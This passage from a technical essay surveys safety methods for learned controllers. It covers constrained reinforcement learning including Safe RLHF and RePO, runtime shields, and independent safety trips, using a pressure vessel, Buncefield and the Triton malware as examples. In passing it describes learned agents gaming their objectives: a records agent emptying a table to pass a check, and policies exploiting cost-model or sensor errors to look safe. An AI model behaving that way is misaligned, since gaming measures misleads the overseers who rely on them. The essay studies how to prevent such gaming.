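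In simulations of a paper machine and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard chemical-plant benchmark, 4.4% of the approved policies were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. In theory, a policy has at most a 10% chance of being both unsafe and approved. This guarantee assumes that the policy comes from the same population as the other 500, so an engineer who trains many policies and submits the best-looking one could invalidate the guarantee. It also covers only the operating conditions that the engineers specified, which might not include a blocked cooling line.

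### Safe RLHF

The harm in a language model's answer is harder to measure than a physical quantity such as pressure. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained one network to score how helpful an answer is and another, the cost model, to score how harmful it is. Annotators compared answers for helpfulness and harmfulness separately, and labelled each answer safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. The cost model learned to give unsafe answers positive scores and safe answers negative ones.

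Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less, but Dai and colleagues found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost and enforced the limit with a multiplier. They trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds, and from the second round they added new prompts that had provoked harmful answers. On their evaluation prompts, human annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. The model also became more helpful. The extra prompts and annotations probably contributed, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the constraint.

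They also compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights traded one quality for the other, and even the middle weights, 1 and 2, produced smaller improvements than the multiplier. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value should allow an equally good policy. They may not have tried the best weight, or changing the weight during training may help, as resetting the reference policy did in the experiments by Ackermann and colleagues.

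An average limit is weaker still when costs can be negative. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5 and the model passes, although the second answer is unsafe. They started one experiment with a model that met the average limit while nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under that limit did not make it safer.

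Their method, RePO, replaces each negative cost with zero, so very safe answers can't offset harmful ones. The table shows the share of answers that two judges considered safe.

| Starting model | Training | Cost model | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Instruction tuning only | 41.6% | 22.0% |
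| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% |

RePO did better by both measures, and it made the models slightly more helpful, while Safe RLHF made them slightly less helpful. GPT-4's verdicts are better evidence than the cost model's, because RePO had trained against that cost model. The two also judged responses to different sets of prompts, so the gap between their results doesn't show how far the cost model was wrong. RePO's multiplier never falls, as with any limit of zero, so Peng and colleagues had to cap it.

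According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the HC-RLHF method replaces the average limit with one that holds with high confidence, and the RAD method constrains the whole distribution of costs. That paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the balance between reward and cost while the model generates its answer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the multiplier method to models that also process images.

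Safe RLHF still includes a KL penalty, which is useful because a cost model can be as wrong about unfamiliar answers as a reward model. In Dai and colleagues' second and third rounds, the cost model correctly classified about 85% of test answers as safe or unsafe. A policy that finds harmful answers that the cost model misclassifies as safe can raise its reward without raising its measured cost.

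### Whether constraints only move the problem

Critics can fairly object that a constraint has the same weakness as a reward, since someone still has to choose the harm, measure it and set the limit. The records agent's designers could add a cost for every deleted record that wasn't a duplicate. This would stop the agent from emptying the table to pass the check, but it wouldn't penalize sending the customer list to a stranger.

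One advantage of constraints is that some limits are much easier to state than a complete objective. A resident can say that a house should stay between 20 and 25 degrees without knowing how much electricity a degree of discomfort is worth. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies of building control that found 68 different reward structures, with weights chosen by trial. In their own experiments, energy use was highly sensitive to the weight between about 0.05 and 0.4, and at the lowest weights the best policy was to leave the heating off. Different algorithms could also behave quite differently with the same weight.

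This advantage depends on having a measurable harm with a known threshold. The vessel's designers can calculate a pressure limit from its construction, but nobody can calculate how harmful an answer is. Annotators in the Safe RLHF study agreed on safety only 66.5% of the time. They agreed 61.7% of the time when giving a single overall preference, so judging safety separately made the task only slightly easier.

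An average limit also loses some of the advantage, because it needs a second number. Engineers can justify a pressure limit of 9 bar, but they would struggle to justify allowing 1 minute a day above it. Average limits make more sense for harms that accumulate, such as emissions or wear on a pump, where the total matters and several good days can offset a bad one.

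## Runtime shields: checking each action before it is taken

A shield applies the 9-bar limit to every decision, so engineers don't have to choose how many minutes above it to allow. Suppose the vessel's learned controller decides once a minute whether to add heat, hold it steady or cut it. Before each decision takes effect, the shield

1. reads the state, which here is the pressure and how fast it is changing;
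2. takes the action that the policy proposes;
3. predicts where that action would lead, using a model of the vessel;
4. tests the prediction against the limit;
5. passes the action if it meets the test, and changes it if it doesn't.

A shield can change an action in several ways. Masking removes the actions that fail the test and lets the policy choose among the rest. Replacement substitutes a fixed fallback, such as cutting the heat. Projection moves the action to the nearest one that passes. The table shows what happens when adding heat is the only action that fails.

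| Response | Add heat | Hold | Cut heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Mask | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Replace with cutting the heat | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Project to the nearest allowed action | 0% | 90% | 10% |

All three responses prevent the failing action, but replacement makes the controller cut the heat seven times as often as before.

### Why checking the next state is not enough

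Suppose the pressure is 8.5 bar and rising at 0.4 bar a minute. The vessel stores a lot of heat, so each minute with the heater off slows the rise by only 0.1 bar a minute. If the controller holds the heat steady, the next reading will be 8.9 bar. A shield that checks only the next reading would allow this action, but even if the heater were then turned off, the pressure would climb to 9.2, 9.4 and finally 9.5 bar.

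Braking immediately would not be enough either, because the pressure would still rise by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 bar over the next three minutes and peak at 9.1 bar. So although every reading so far is below 9 bar, the vessel is already outside its safe set, which is the set of states from which some sequence of actions can still keep it within its limits.

If the pressure is rising at rate v, it climbs by a further v(v − 0.1)/0.2 bar under full braking. Subtracting this from 9 bar gives the edge of the safe set.

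| Rate of rise (bar per minute) | Highest safe pressure (bar) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 |
| 0.2 | 8.9 |
| 0.3 | 8.7 |
| 0.4 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 |

A proper shield tests whether the next state is inside this set. At 8.1 bar and rising at 0.4, holding the heat leads to 8.5 bar at the same rate, which is outside the set. Cutting it leads to 8.4 bar and a rate of 0.3, which is inside. The shield must therefore require the cut while the pressure is still 0.9 bar below the limit. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car that is heading towards a cliff and has to slow down long before it reaches the edge.

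### What a mask does to the penalised policy

Masking fits exactly into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Let Q be the total probability that the reference policy q gives to the allowed actions. Dividing their probabilities by Q, and setting all the others to zero, gives a masked reference. For any policy p that uses only allowed actions,

KL(p‖q) = KL(p‖masked q) + ln(1/Q)

The last term is the same for every such policy, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The best policy therefore follows the same formula as before, q(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z, except that Z sums over only the allowed actions and every other action has probability zero. Masking an action is the same as giving it a reference probability of zero, and it leaves the odds between the remaining actions unchanged.

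In the earlier heater example, with a penalty weight β of 0.05, the policy chose full heat in more than 99.99% of decisions. Masking full heat sets its probability to zero however large its reward, and the policy then chooses among the other settings in the operators' proportions because they all earn the same reward. When the cooling line is blocked, the penalty discourages cutting the heat, but if the mask rules out every other action, the policy cuts the heat every time. The policy still diverges widely from the original reference, but no allowed action has a smaller penalty.

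If a policy gives all its probability to blocked actions, the allowed actions have no probability to rescale. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) handles this case by choosing uniformly among the allowed actions.

For a single decision, applying the mask after training gives the same policy as training with it. But in a plant, r(a) includes future rewards, which change when the mask rules out later actions. A policy trained without the mask might steer the plant toward a high-reward state that the mask then prevents it from reaching, so designers have reason to keep the mask on during training.

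### Three ways to build the test

Alshiekh and colleagues build shields from rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always hold, what must happen next and what must hold until something else happens. A program translates each rule into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks whether the system has broken the rule. If the rule is that a valve must stay open for three seconds, the automaton tracks how long the valve has been open. The program combines the automaton with a coarse model of the plant and treats the result as a game in which the controller responds to the plant's worst possible move. It keeps only the states from which the controller can always avoid breaking the rule, and the shield allows only actions that keep the system in those states. The model can leave out details that don't affect the rule, which keeps the calculation manageable, but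 it must include everything the real plant might do.

A control barrier function gives each state a margin h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The shield requires h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · h(current state), where α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.2, a margin of 0.5 bar can shrink to no less than 0.4 bar in the next minute, and the permitted loss gets smaller as the vessel approaches the edge. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, approximate the action's effect on the margin with a straight line, which gives the smallest sufficient correction in one calculation. If the proposed heater setting would leave a margin of 0.3 bar where the rule requires 0.4, and each percentage point of heat uses up 0.02 bar, the shield lowers the setting by 5 points. The margin has to account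 for how fast the pressure is rising as well as its current level, or the shield will have the same flaw as one that checks only the next reading.

A predictive safety filter simulates the proposed action followed by a fallback, such as full braking. It passes the action if the simulated run stays within the limits and ends in a state that engineers already know to be safe. With the pressure at 8.1 bar and rising at 0.4, it would simulate a minute of steady heat followed by braking, find a peak of 9.1 bar and reject the action. This avoids calculating the whole safe set in advance. According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the standard numerical method cannot calculate that set for more than six continuous state variables. However, the filter will reject some safe actions if the simulation is too short for the fallback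 to finish, or if a better fallback exists.

### When filtering costs no performance

Oh and colleagues prove that a shield need not reduce a policy's final performance, although many researchers have assumed that shields make policies learn more slowly and perform worse. They consider a perfect filter, which changes only those actions that could take the system out of the largest possible safe set. This filter leaves every safe policy unchanged and makes every other policy safe. The best policy that training can find with the filter on is therefore as good as the best safe policy. Any algorithm that would converge in an ordinary problem of this kind also converges with the filter in place.

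The proof requires every training run to start inside the safe set, the plant's behaviour and the rewards to stay the same over time, and the same filter to remain on after training. The proof compares the policy only with other safe policies, so an unsafe policy could still collect more reward.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium. One task was to reach a goal without hitting pillars or walls, and the other was to circle quickly inside a walled square. One filter used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. It allowed some violations, though fewer than CPO or training without a filter. The other filter simulated a learned fallback at each step to check that the car could stop. It had no violations in five training runs of each task, and its policies matched or exceeded the final scores of both CPO and unfiltered training.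 The car also learned the circling task faster with this filter, probably because it didn't waste time on crashes.

A stopped car is safe, which makes this test easier than many industrial ones. A reactor can keep producing heat after the controller shuts off the feed, so its designers have to find a safe resting state and show that the fallback can reach it.

### When some risk is acceptable

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation, even a very unlikely one. In a plant with random disturbances, that could rule out almost every action. Designers might instead set a small limit on the probability of violation, but Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can then guarantee that limit in every system without also interfering with some policies that already meet it.

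For example, suppose the vessel receives feed A or feed B with equal probability, and running hot has a 10% chance of taking the pressure above 9 bar with either. The limit on this risk is 5% per batch. A policy that runs hot with only one of the feeds meets the limit, but a policy that runs hot with both exceeds it. When a batch of A arrives and the policy proposes running hot, whether the shield should allow it depends on what the policy would have done with B, which the shield cannot observe.

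An earlier design, the δ-shield, compares each action with the safest one available and blocks it if the added risk is too large. Small risks can accumulate over many steps, so this does not guarantee a limit on the overall risk. Heck and colleagues start with a classical shield and go through a log of past decisions, adding each one to the permitted set only if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. An online version does this between runs, using the decisions it has just blocked, because updating the shield during a run would break the guarantee.

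The table shows results for a simulated delivery drone that has to avoid obstacles and other drones. Its policy did not account for safety and, without a shield, had a 24% chance of failure, above the limit of 20%.

| Shield | Chance of failure | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0% | 20.7% |
| δ-shield | 24.0% | 100% |
| Built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built online | 16.0% | 53.8% |
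| Built from a log, ignoring earlier steps | 5.4% | 23.9% |

The δ-shield had no effect here. The new shields allowed two to three times as many actions as the classical shield while staying within the limit, but they had to keep track of earlier steps. Even the slowest handled about 700 decisions a second, far more than a process controller needs. The guarantee requires the exact probability of every transition, which engineers can calculate for a simulated drone but not for most plants.

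### Recovery shields that learn the dynamics

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) does not assume that designers know how the system behaves. Its shield learns a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction an uncertainty range, which is wider where data are scarce. The shield uses this model to predict what would happen if the system took the proposed action and then switched to a simple backup controller. It allows the action only if the whole range of likely outcomes stays within the limits and ends in a region where the backup controller can keep the system indefinitely.

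Each check has a small probability of error, and these probabilities add up over many steps. With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 per step, the system is guaranteed only a 90% probability of staying safe over 1,000 steps. Measured safety was better, as these selected results from the end of training show. Each cell gives the average reward and the probability of staying safe.

| Task | Recovery shield | CPO | PPO with a cost multiplier |
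|---|---|---|---|
| Drive up a hill without hitting a wall | 91.3, 100% | −30.4, 99.5% | 73.2, 88.4% |
| Reach a target around an obstacle | 22.9, 100% | 15.3, 93.9% | 34.2, 0% |
| Balance a pole while moving at a set speed | 30.7, 100% | 152.0, 98.0% | 171.0, 81.1% |

In the pole task, the recovery shield eliminated the remaining 2% of failures but earned only a fifth of CPO's reward. The shield also had an advantage in this comparison, because it started with a backup controller and a known safe region, which the other methods lacked. The shielded system still broke its limits early in training, before the model had enough data for reliable uncertainty estimates. A real vessel would need other protection during that period.

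### Convex action correction in a reactor

The process-control paper in which Durkin and colleagues argued for learning from plant records also tests a way to correct a finished controller at run time. They trained a neural network to predict a cost from the reactor's state and the proposed action. The cost was the distance from the target polymer concentration plus the distance from the target temperature. They built the network so that, in any given state, the cost is a convex function of the action, shaped like a bowl with no false low points. At each step, the program moves the policy's action a short way downhill:

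new action = action − η · (slope of the cost)

where η is a step size that they had to tune, because large steps caused overshoots and instability.

They tested this on the simulated polymerisation reactor, during start-up and two changes of product grade. Scores range from 0 for the worst recorded run to 100 for the best.

| Controller | Start-up | Grade change to hotter, less polymer | Grade change to cooler, more polymer |
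|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the records | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 |
| Imitation of the records | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 |
| Imitation, corrected | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| Implicit Q-learning, corrected | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 |

The correction greatly improved the weak controller but barely changed the strong one's average score. It also raised the strong controller's worst start-up score from 72.7 to 81.1, which may matter more in a plant than the average.

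An ordinary network predicted the cost more accurately than the convex one, with an average error of 0.47 compared with 2.20, but its corrections controlled the reactor less well. The two networks' corrections often moved the coolant temperature in opposite directions. A correction depends on the slope of the cost, and a network can predict the cost accurately and still get the slope wrong.

Durkin and colleagues call this a safety layer, but it does not enforce a limit. The reaction runs away at about 365 kelvin, but the correction does not check for that temperature and only moves the reactor towards its targets. As they suggest, a stricter version could penalise the predicted distance over a limit, but it would still not enforce that limit unless the program also refused actions that failed a test.

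### When the model or the measurements are wrong

Suppose the vessel's cooling line becomes partly blocked, so that full braking lowers the rate of rise by only 0.05 bar a minute each minute. The shield would still treat a pressure of 8.4 bar, rising at 0.4 bar a minute, as safe. But even under full braking, the pressure would climb another 1.4 bar to 9.8, only 0.2 bar below the independent trip. Engineers could design the shield for the slower braking from the start, but this would reduce output. At 8 bar, the fastest rise the shield could allow would drop from 0.5 bar a minute to 0.3.

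Ju and colleagues found a related problem when their filter used a simulator to predict how an action would affect safety. Errors in the simulator could push the correction in the wrong direction. They replaced the simulator with a network that learns the effect of each action from observed outcomes, and this worked better when conditions changed.

Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, estimate the safe set itself from data. They make a cautious estimate of the probability of staying safe from each state, lower where data are scarce, and keep only the states where this estimate is high enough. Searching for a large safe set tends to pick out states that look safe by chance, so they test the result on fresh data before the shield uses it. The method needs a small safe set to start from and a suitable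 mathematical description of the state. It also can't account for a blocked cooling line if the data contain no blockages.

Missing measurements can cause the same kind of error. In Durkin and colleagues' reactor, the temperature at which the reaction runs away depends partly on the concentration of initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction. The controller has no measurement of this concentration, so two reactors could give identical readings when only one is safe. The controller does receive the rates at which its temperature and concentration errors are changing, which provide a clue. Goodall's shield allows for measurement noise by starting each prediction from a range of possible states, but neither approach would help with a stuck pressure gauge.

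### When no safe action is left

If the model is correct and the system starts in a safe state, at least one action always passes the shield's test. But a fault or an unexpected disturbance can still push the vessel to 8.5 bar with the pressure rising at 0.4, where every action fails. Designers have to decide in advance what the shield should do in that case.

Goodall's shield switches to the backup controller, whether or not that controller can recover. Heck and colleagues define the safest actions as those with the lowest achievable risk, so their shields always have an action available, even if that risk is high. In the vessel, both approaches would lead to full braking and a peak of 9.1 bar. Hashimoto and colleagues end or reset the run once the state leaves the safe set, which is possible in a simulator but not in a plant with a reaction under way.

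Ju and colleagues train several networks to predict safety and let the filter fall further short of its condition when the networks disagree. With enough disagreement, the filter in the earlier example would lower the heater by only 2.5 percentage points instead of 5. This prevents violent corrections based on unreliable estimates, which makes sense for a walking robot. In a pressure vessel, it would weaken the shield in unfamiliar states, where the operators most need it, so a fixed fallback seems better.

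### Policies that lean on the shield

If a shield replaces every request for full heat with a steady setting, requesting full heat and requesting the steady setting produce the same result and earn the same reward. Training then doesn't teach the policy to prefer the safe request. Oh and colleagues' proof covers only the policy and filter together, so it doesn't rule this out. In Goodall's experiments, the policy was still unsafe on its own at the end of training, even though the program had cut off its rewards after any simulated violation. An engineer who switched off such a shield for maintenance would be left with a dangerous controller.

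Ju and colleagues add a training penalty on the squared distance between the action the policy proposes and the one the filter allows. This resembles a divergence penalty with the filter's output as the reference, and it trains the policy to need fewer corrections. They tested the complete method on a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to walk on flat ground. The robot stayed up more often with this method than with no filter or a standard learned barrier function, on both flat and uneven ground, with random pushes or errors in its movements. The experiment did not isolate the effect of the added penalty.

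### Overrides that surprise operators

A policy that keeps proposing an unsafe action can also make the controls oscillate. The shield cuts the heat, the pressure drops, the policy proposes full heat again, and the shield cuts it again. Oh and colleagues note that researchers have seen this "chattering" in earlier systems whose policies did not account for the filter. If the filter is on during training, the policy can learn a smoother route because its training reflects the lost reward.

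Barrier functions help by slowing the approach to the edge of the safe region, and projection helps by making the smallest correction that keeps the action safe. Looking further ahead lets a filter act earlier and more gently, but looking too far ahead makes it overcautious. Ju and colleagues got the best results by predicting safety half a second ahead. When they doubled that, the filter intervened more often and the robot performed worse. In an extreme case, Goodall's shield intervened at every step on a simulated hopping robot, so the backup controller chose every action while the robot stayed safe and collected the full reward for not falling.

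None of these experiments involved plant operators, who already tend to switch off controllers whose moves they don't understand. The vessel's shield cuts the heat at 8.1 bar, when the pressure is close to normal and well below the limit. An operator watching only the pressure gauge would see no need for the cut and might switch the shield off. Displaying the predicted peak of 9.1 bar next to the override would at least explain the cut.

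## Safety instrumented systems: an independent trip

If an operator switches the shield off, or a stuck gauge gives both the shield and the controller a false reading, the vessel still has its trip at 10 bar. The trip compares one pressure reading with one number and doesn't predict what will happen over the next few minutes. Because it is simple, engineers can estimate how often it will fail, as long as the cause of the emergency doesn't also disable the trip.

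### Three parts and a safe state

The trip consists of a sensor, a logic solver and the final elements that act on the vessel. In *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a chapter for engineering students in Norway, Lundteigen (2026) calls each task these parts perform together a safety instrumented function. Cutting the heat at 10 bar is one example. Several functions can share a logic solver, which makes them dependent on one another. Engineers generally accept this dependence because the emergencies those functions respond to are unlikely to happen at the same time.

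Large plants have several of these systems. On an offshore platform, a process shutdown system closes the valves around one piece of equipment. If that fails, an emergency shutdown system can isolate larger areas and cut the main power. A third system detects fire and gas. If one logic solver ran all three, a single fault could disable them all.

Each function moves the plant to a safe state, in which the risk of harm is acceptably low. For the vessel, that means heat off and vent open. Engineers choose devices that go to this state automatically when something breaks. If a valve loses power, a spring moves it to its safe position. If a transmitter detects an internal fault, it sends a reading outside its normal range, and the logic solver can trip on that reading.

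Stopping a process is not always safe. Lundteigen points out that a nuclear plant has to keep its cooling water flowing, and that some chemical processes must continue until the reaction is complete because interrupting them could cause a runaway. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, notes that some equipment stays safe only while something continuously controls it. If a learned controller runs a process like that, the safety system can't disconnect the controller unless another one is ready to take over.

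### From a list of hazards to an integrity level

Manufacturers of safety equipment mostly follow the standard IEC 61508, while the owners and builders of process plants follow IEC 61511, which derives from it. Both standards base the required reliability on an analysis of the plant's hazards. Lundteigen (2026) describes the usual steps in *Functional Safety*.

The first is a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. People who know the plant's design, operation and maintenance go through its drawings one section at a time. They combine a quantity such as pressure with a guideword such as "more" or "reverse", then ask what could cause that deviation and what would follow. For the vessel, the causes of "more pressure" might include a blocked cooling line, a heater stuck on, and a controller that sets the heat too high.

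In the next step, layers of protection analysis, the team estimates how often each serious case would occur. They multiply the estimated frequency of each cause by the probability that each existing protection fails, then add up the results. If the total exceeds the frequency that the company or regulator will tolerate, a new safety function has to bring it down to that level.

In one of Lundteigen's examples, a valve on the outlet of a separator tank closes unexpectedly once a year, and the tolerable frequency of overpressure is once in 1,000 years. The tank's protection must therefore reduce the frequency by a factor of 1,000. A mechanical relief valve provides a factor of 10. The safety instrumented function must provide the remaining factor of 100, so it may fail at most once in 100 demands.

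The standards group such requirements into four safety integrity levels. Each level limits the probability of failure on demand for functions needed less than about once a year, and the rate of dangerous failures for functions needed more often.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per million hours, for frequent demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 to 10 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.1 to 1 |
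| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.001 to 0.01 |

A requirement of exactly 0.01 is on the border between levels 1 and 2, and Lundteigen chooses the stricter level 2. The level also determines how carefully engineers must design the hardware and write the software, because a calculated probability leaves out some kinds of mistake. For example, the manufacturer ABB forbids loops in safety programs written in one of its controller's languages.

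Lundteigen allows the analysis to credit the ordinary control system with reducing the frequency of a hazard by a factor of 10 at most, and only if the hazard did not start in the control system itself. The control system therefore gets no credit if the learned controller overheats the vessel. Claiming a larger factor would mean claiming that the control system is as reliable as a safety function, without doing the work that the standards require to show it.

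### Why a shield beside the controller doesn't count

Independence starts with the separate sensors, logic, final elements and utilities already described. HSE also recommends different technology (such as relief valves), separate maintenance and test procedures, and physical distance.

A shield that runs beside the controller usually meets none of these conditions. It reads the same pressure transmitter, runs on the same computer or one with the same power supply, and sends its correction to the same heater switch. If the switch's contacts weld together, the vessel will keep heating even when the shield commands zero heat, but the trip can still cut the power because it opens a different breaker.

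In the layers of protection analysis, such a shield is part of the control system. It shares that system's single factor of 10 and gets no credit for hazards that the controller causes, which are the ones it is meant to prevent. A good shield is still worth having because it reduces how often the trip has to act, but the company can't use it to justify a less reliable trip.

Engineers could give the shield its own transmitter, logic solver and breaker, and develop its code to the standard. It would then be a safety instrumented function with a more complicated rule than "trip at 10 bar". The rule would be hard to prove correct because it depends on a model of the vessel that may become wrong when a cooling line blocks.

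Some plants run their control and safety programs in one controller. The 61508 Association (2023), a British industry group, notes that both programs may then run on the same processor and share an engineering workstation. Software tools help keep the programs separate, but it is harder to show that they are independent. Separate systems sometimes share final elements too. Lundteigen describes offshore platforms where two shutdown systems close the same valve, each through its own solenoid. She calls this partial independence, since neither system can close the valve if it jams.

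### How often the trip fails

Suppose the vessel's transmitter, logic solver and breaker together average 2 undetected dangerous failures per million hours. A dangerous failure is one that would prevent the trip from working, and it is undetected if no alarm reveals it. Technicians test the whole trip once a year, or every 8,760 hours, and repair any faults they find.

By the end of the year, the probability that the trip has failed is about 1.75%. Just after a test it is close to zero. The average over the year is half the final value:

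failure rate × test interval / 2 = 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0088

This probability of failure on demand is within the range for level 2. Multiplying it by the number of demands a year gives the frequency of the hazard. If the pressure reaches 10 bar once every ten years, the trip will fail about once every 1,100 years.

Now the company installs a learned optimiser, which runs the vessel closer to its limits, and demands on the trip rise to one a year. The trip is as reliable as before, but the hazard now occurs about once in 114 years. If the company tolerates the hazard at most once in 1,000 years, the trip no longer meets that target.

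The reward might even encourage this. In the earlier example, a hot day earned 6 extra units. If the output lost in a trip is worth 500 units, a policy that runs hot all year gains 2,190 units and still comes out ahead after one trip. But on each demand, the trip has a 0.9% chance of being out of order. Designers can add a penalty for every demand, but they have to anticipate the problem.

The table compares ways of restoring the original protection, assuming one demand a year. In those with more than one channel, any single channel can trip the vessel.

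| Trip | Average probability of failure | Hazard about once in |
|---|---|---|
| One channel, yearly test | 0.0088 | 114 years |
| One channel, monthly test | 0.0007 | 1,400 years |
| Two channels, yearly test | 0.0010 | 1,000 years |
| Three channels, yearly test | 0.0009 | 1,100 years |

Two fully independent channels would fail together with an average probability of only 0.0001. The table assumes that 10% of failures affect every channel at once. The transmitters might come from the same faulty batch, or a technician might calibrate them all wrongly on the same morning. For two channels, the average is

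(0.9 × 0.0175)² / 3 + 0.1 × 0.0175 / 2 = 0.00008 + 0.00088

The first term is the chance, averaged over the year, that both channels have failed separately, and the second is the chance that they have failed from a common cause. The second term makes up 91% of the total, so a third identical channel would hardly help. A different kind of protection, such as a mechanical relief valve, would share fewer of these causes. Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3*, a catalogue entry for the hardware part of the next edition of IEC 61508, lists new requirements on common-cause failures.

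Multiplying the demand rate by the probability of failure on demand overestimates the hazard rate when demands are frequent. At ten demands a year, it would predict a hazard every 11 years with a single channel. But the channel fails dangerously only about once in 57 years, and the next demand exposes the fault, so hazards can't occur much more often than that if the company then repairs the trip. Yearly tests also lose most of their value, because a demand will usually expose the fault first. The standards therefore use failures per hour instead. A rate of 2 per million hours is only level 1, so the same equipment drops from level 2 to level 1 if an optimiser triggers the trip often enough.

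Plants can check for this, because safety systems normally record when they act. If the true rate were still 0.1 demands a year, the chance of two or more demands in the optimiser's first year would be only 0.5%, so two trips should prompt a review. A year without trips is much weaker evidence that the rate hasn't risen, because even at one demand a year, there is a 37% chance of having none.

### When the controller and the trip share a transmitter

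The product of demand rate and failure probability assumes that whatever causes the demand has no effect on the trip. A more general rule adds up the causes one by one:

hazard frequency = sum over causes of (frequency of the cause × probability that the trip fails, given that cause)

Suppose the company saves money by connecting the controller and the trip to one transmitter, which sticks at a normal reading 0.5 times per million hours. If it sticks at 8 bar, the controller keeps adding heat to speed up the reaction, and the trip never receives a reading of 10 bar. The same fault creates the demand and disables the trip, so the trip's probability of failure is 1 instead of 0.0088.

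This happens about once in 228 years. At 0.1 demands a year, the product rule had given one hazard in 1,100 years from all causes together. Testing the transmitter every month would not help much, because the pressure could pass 10 bar within minutes of the fault.

Training can make the coincidence more likely. If a transmitter reads slightly low when the vessel is hot and short of feed, and the controller's cost signal uses that reading, a policy that holds the vessel in those conditions will appear safer than it is, and training will favour those conditions. A separate transmitter for the trip does not affect the cost signal, so training does not select for its errors unless the controller's transmitter shares them, as two transmitters of the same model might.

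### Buncefield: a switch left out of action

On 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London. The vapour exploded and injured more than 40 people. The tank had a gauge that let staff follow the level, and a separate high-level switch that should have stopped the filling automatically.

The British regulators' 2011 report on the causes found that the gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. On the night of the accident it stuck again, and the switch did not work. The switch's test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The people who installed and operated the switch did not understand what the padlock was for and left the switch without one.

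The design followed the standards' recommendation of a separate sensor and a separate action. But the gauge stuck 14 times in about 15 weeks, a rate of about 50 times a year. Staff had recovered from the earlier cases, so not all of them were demands on the switch, but they left much less margin than an occasional fault would have.

A calculation like the one for the vessel would not have included the switch's failure, because it assumes that a test finds faults and returns the equipment to working order. At Buncefield, the lever used for testing could also leave the switch disabled. Lundteigen calls such problems systematic faults and says that reliability calculations can't always include them, which is why the standards also regulate procedures, documentation and training.

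### Triton: an attack on the safety system

In 2017, intruders installed malware known as Triton on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. According to a US indictment unsealed in 2022, they designed the malware to stop the safety system from protecting the plant while everything appeared normal. Instead, it caused a fault, and the safety system shut the plant down twice.

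The fail-safe design worked because the malware had a defect. A failure rate describes faults that occur at random times, unrelated to the plant's condition. An attacker who can reach both the control system and the safety system could disable the trip and then create the demand. The probability of failure on demand would then be 1, no matter how good the equipment was or how often technicians tested it.

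BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, which gives the draft scope of the next edition of IEC 61508, requires engineers to consider malicious actions in the hazard analysis but leaves security measures to other standards. For the vessel, the risk of attack is another reason to keep the trip's logic solver off the learned controller's network.

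### Hazards that have no trip

A trip set at 10 bar does not prevent damage that builds up at lower pressures. If the learned controller raised output by moving the pressure between 8 and 8.9 bar twenty times a day, the vessel's metal would go through 7,300 cycles a year, which could eventually crack a weld. Lundteigen notes that a leak can start this way during normal operation, and that the first safety system to respond would then be fire and gas detection, which acts only after the vessel has started leaking.

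A typical safety system also won't act if the optimiser makes a thousand batches of polymer at the wrong grade. The BSI draft mainly covers harm to people and the environment, although companies may also use the standard to protect equipment or product.

Some dangerous states have no trip because nobody thought of them. A HAZOP team works from the design and from experience of how people run the plant. A learned optimiser can change several settings at once and settle on a combination the team never discussed, such as low feed with high heat. Lundteigen says that even changing a trip's set point may require engineers to revise the hazard analysis. Replacing the controller seems at least as good a reason to revise it, since the original estimates of how often things go wrong assumed the old controller.

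Even a well-chosen trip gives no protection while it is bypassed. If technicians disable the vessel's trip for 72 hours a year to maintain it while the vessel keeps running, the trip is unavailable 0.8% of the time. This raises its overall probability of failure from 0.0088 to about 0.017, which is outside the range for level 2. The standards require other protection during such periods, and Lundteigen stresses that someone has to monitor it. For example, operators could run the vessel by hand at a lower pressure until the trip is back in service.

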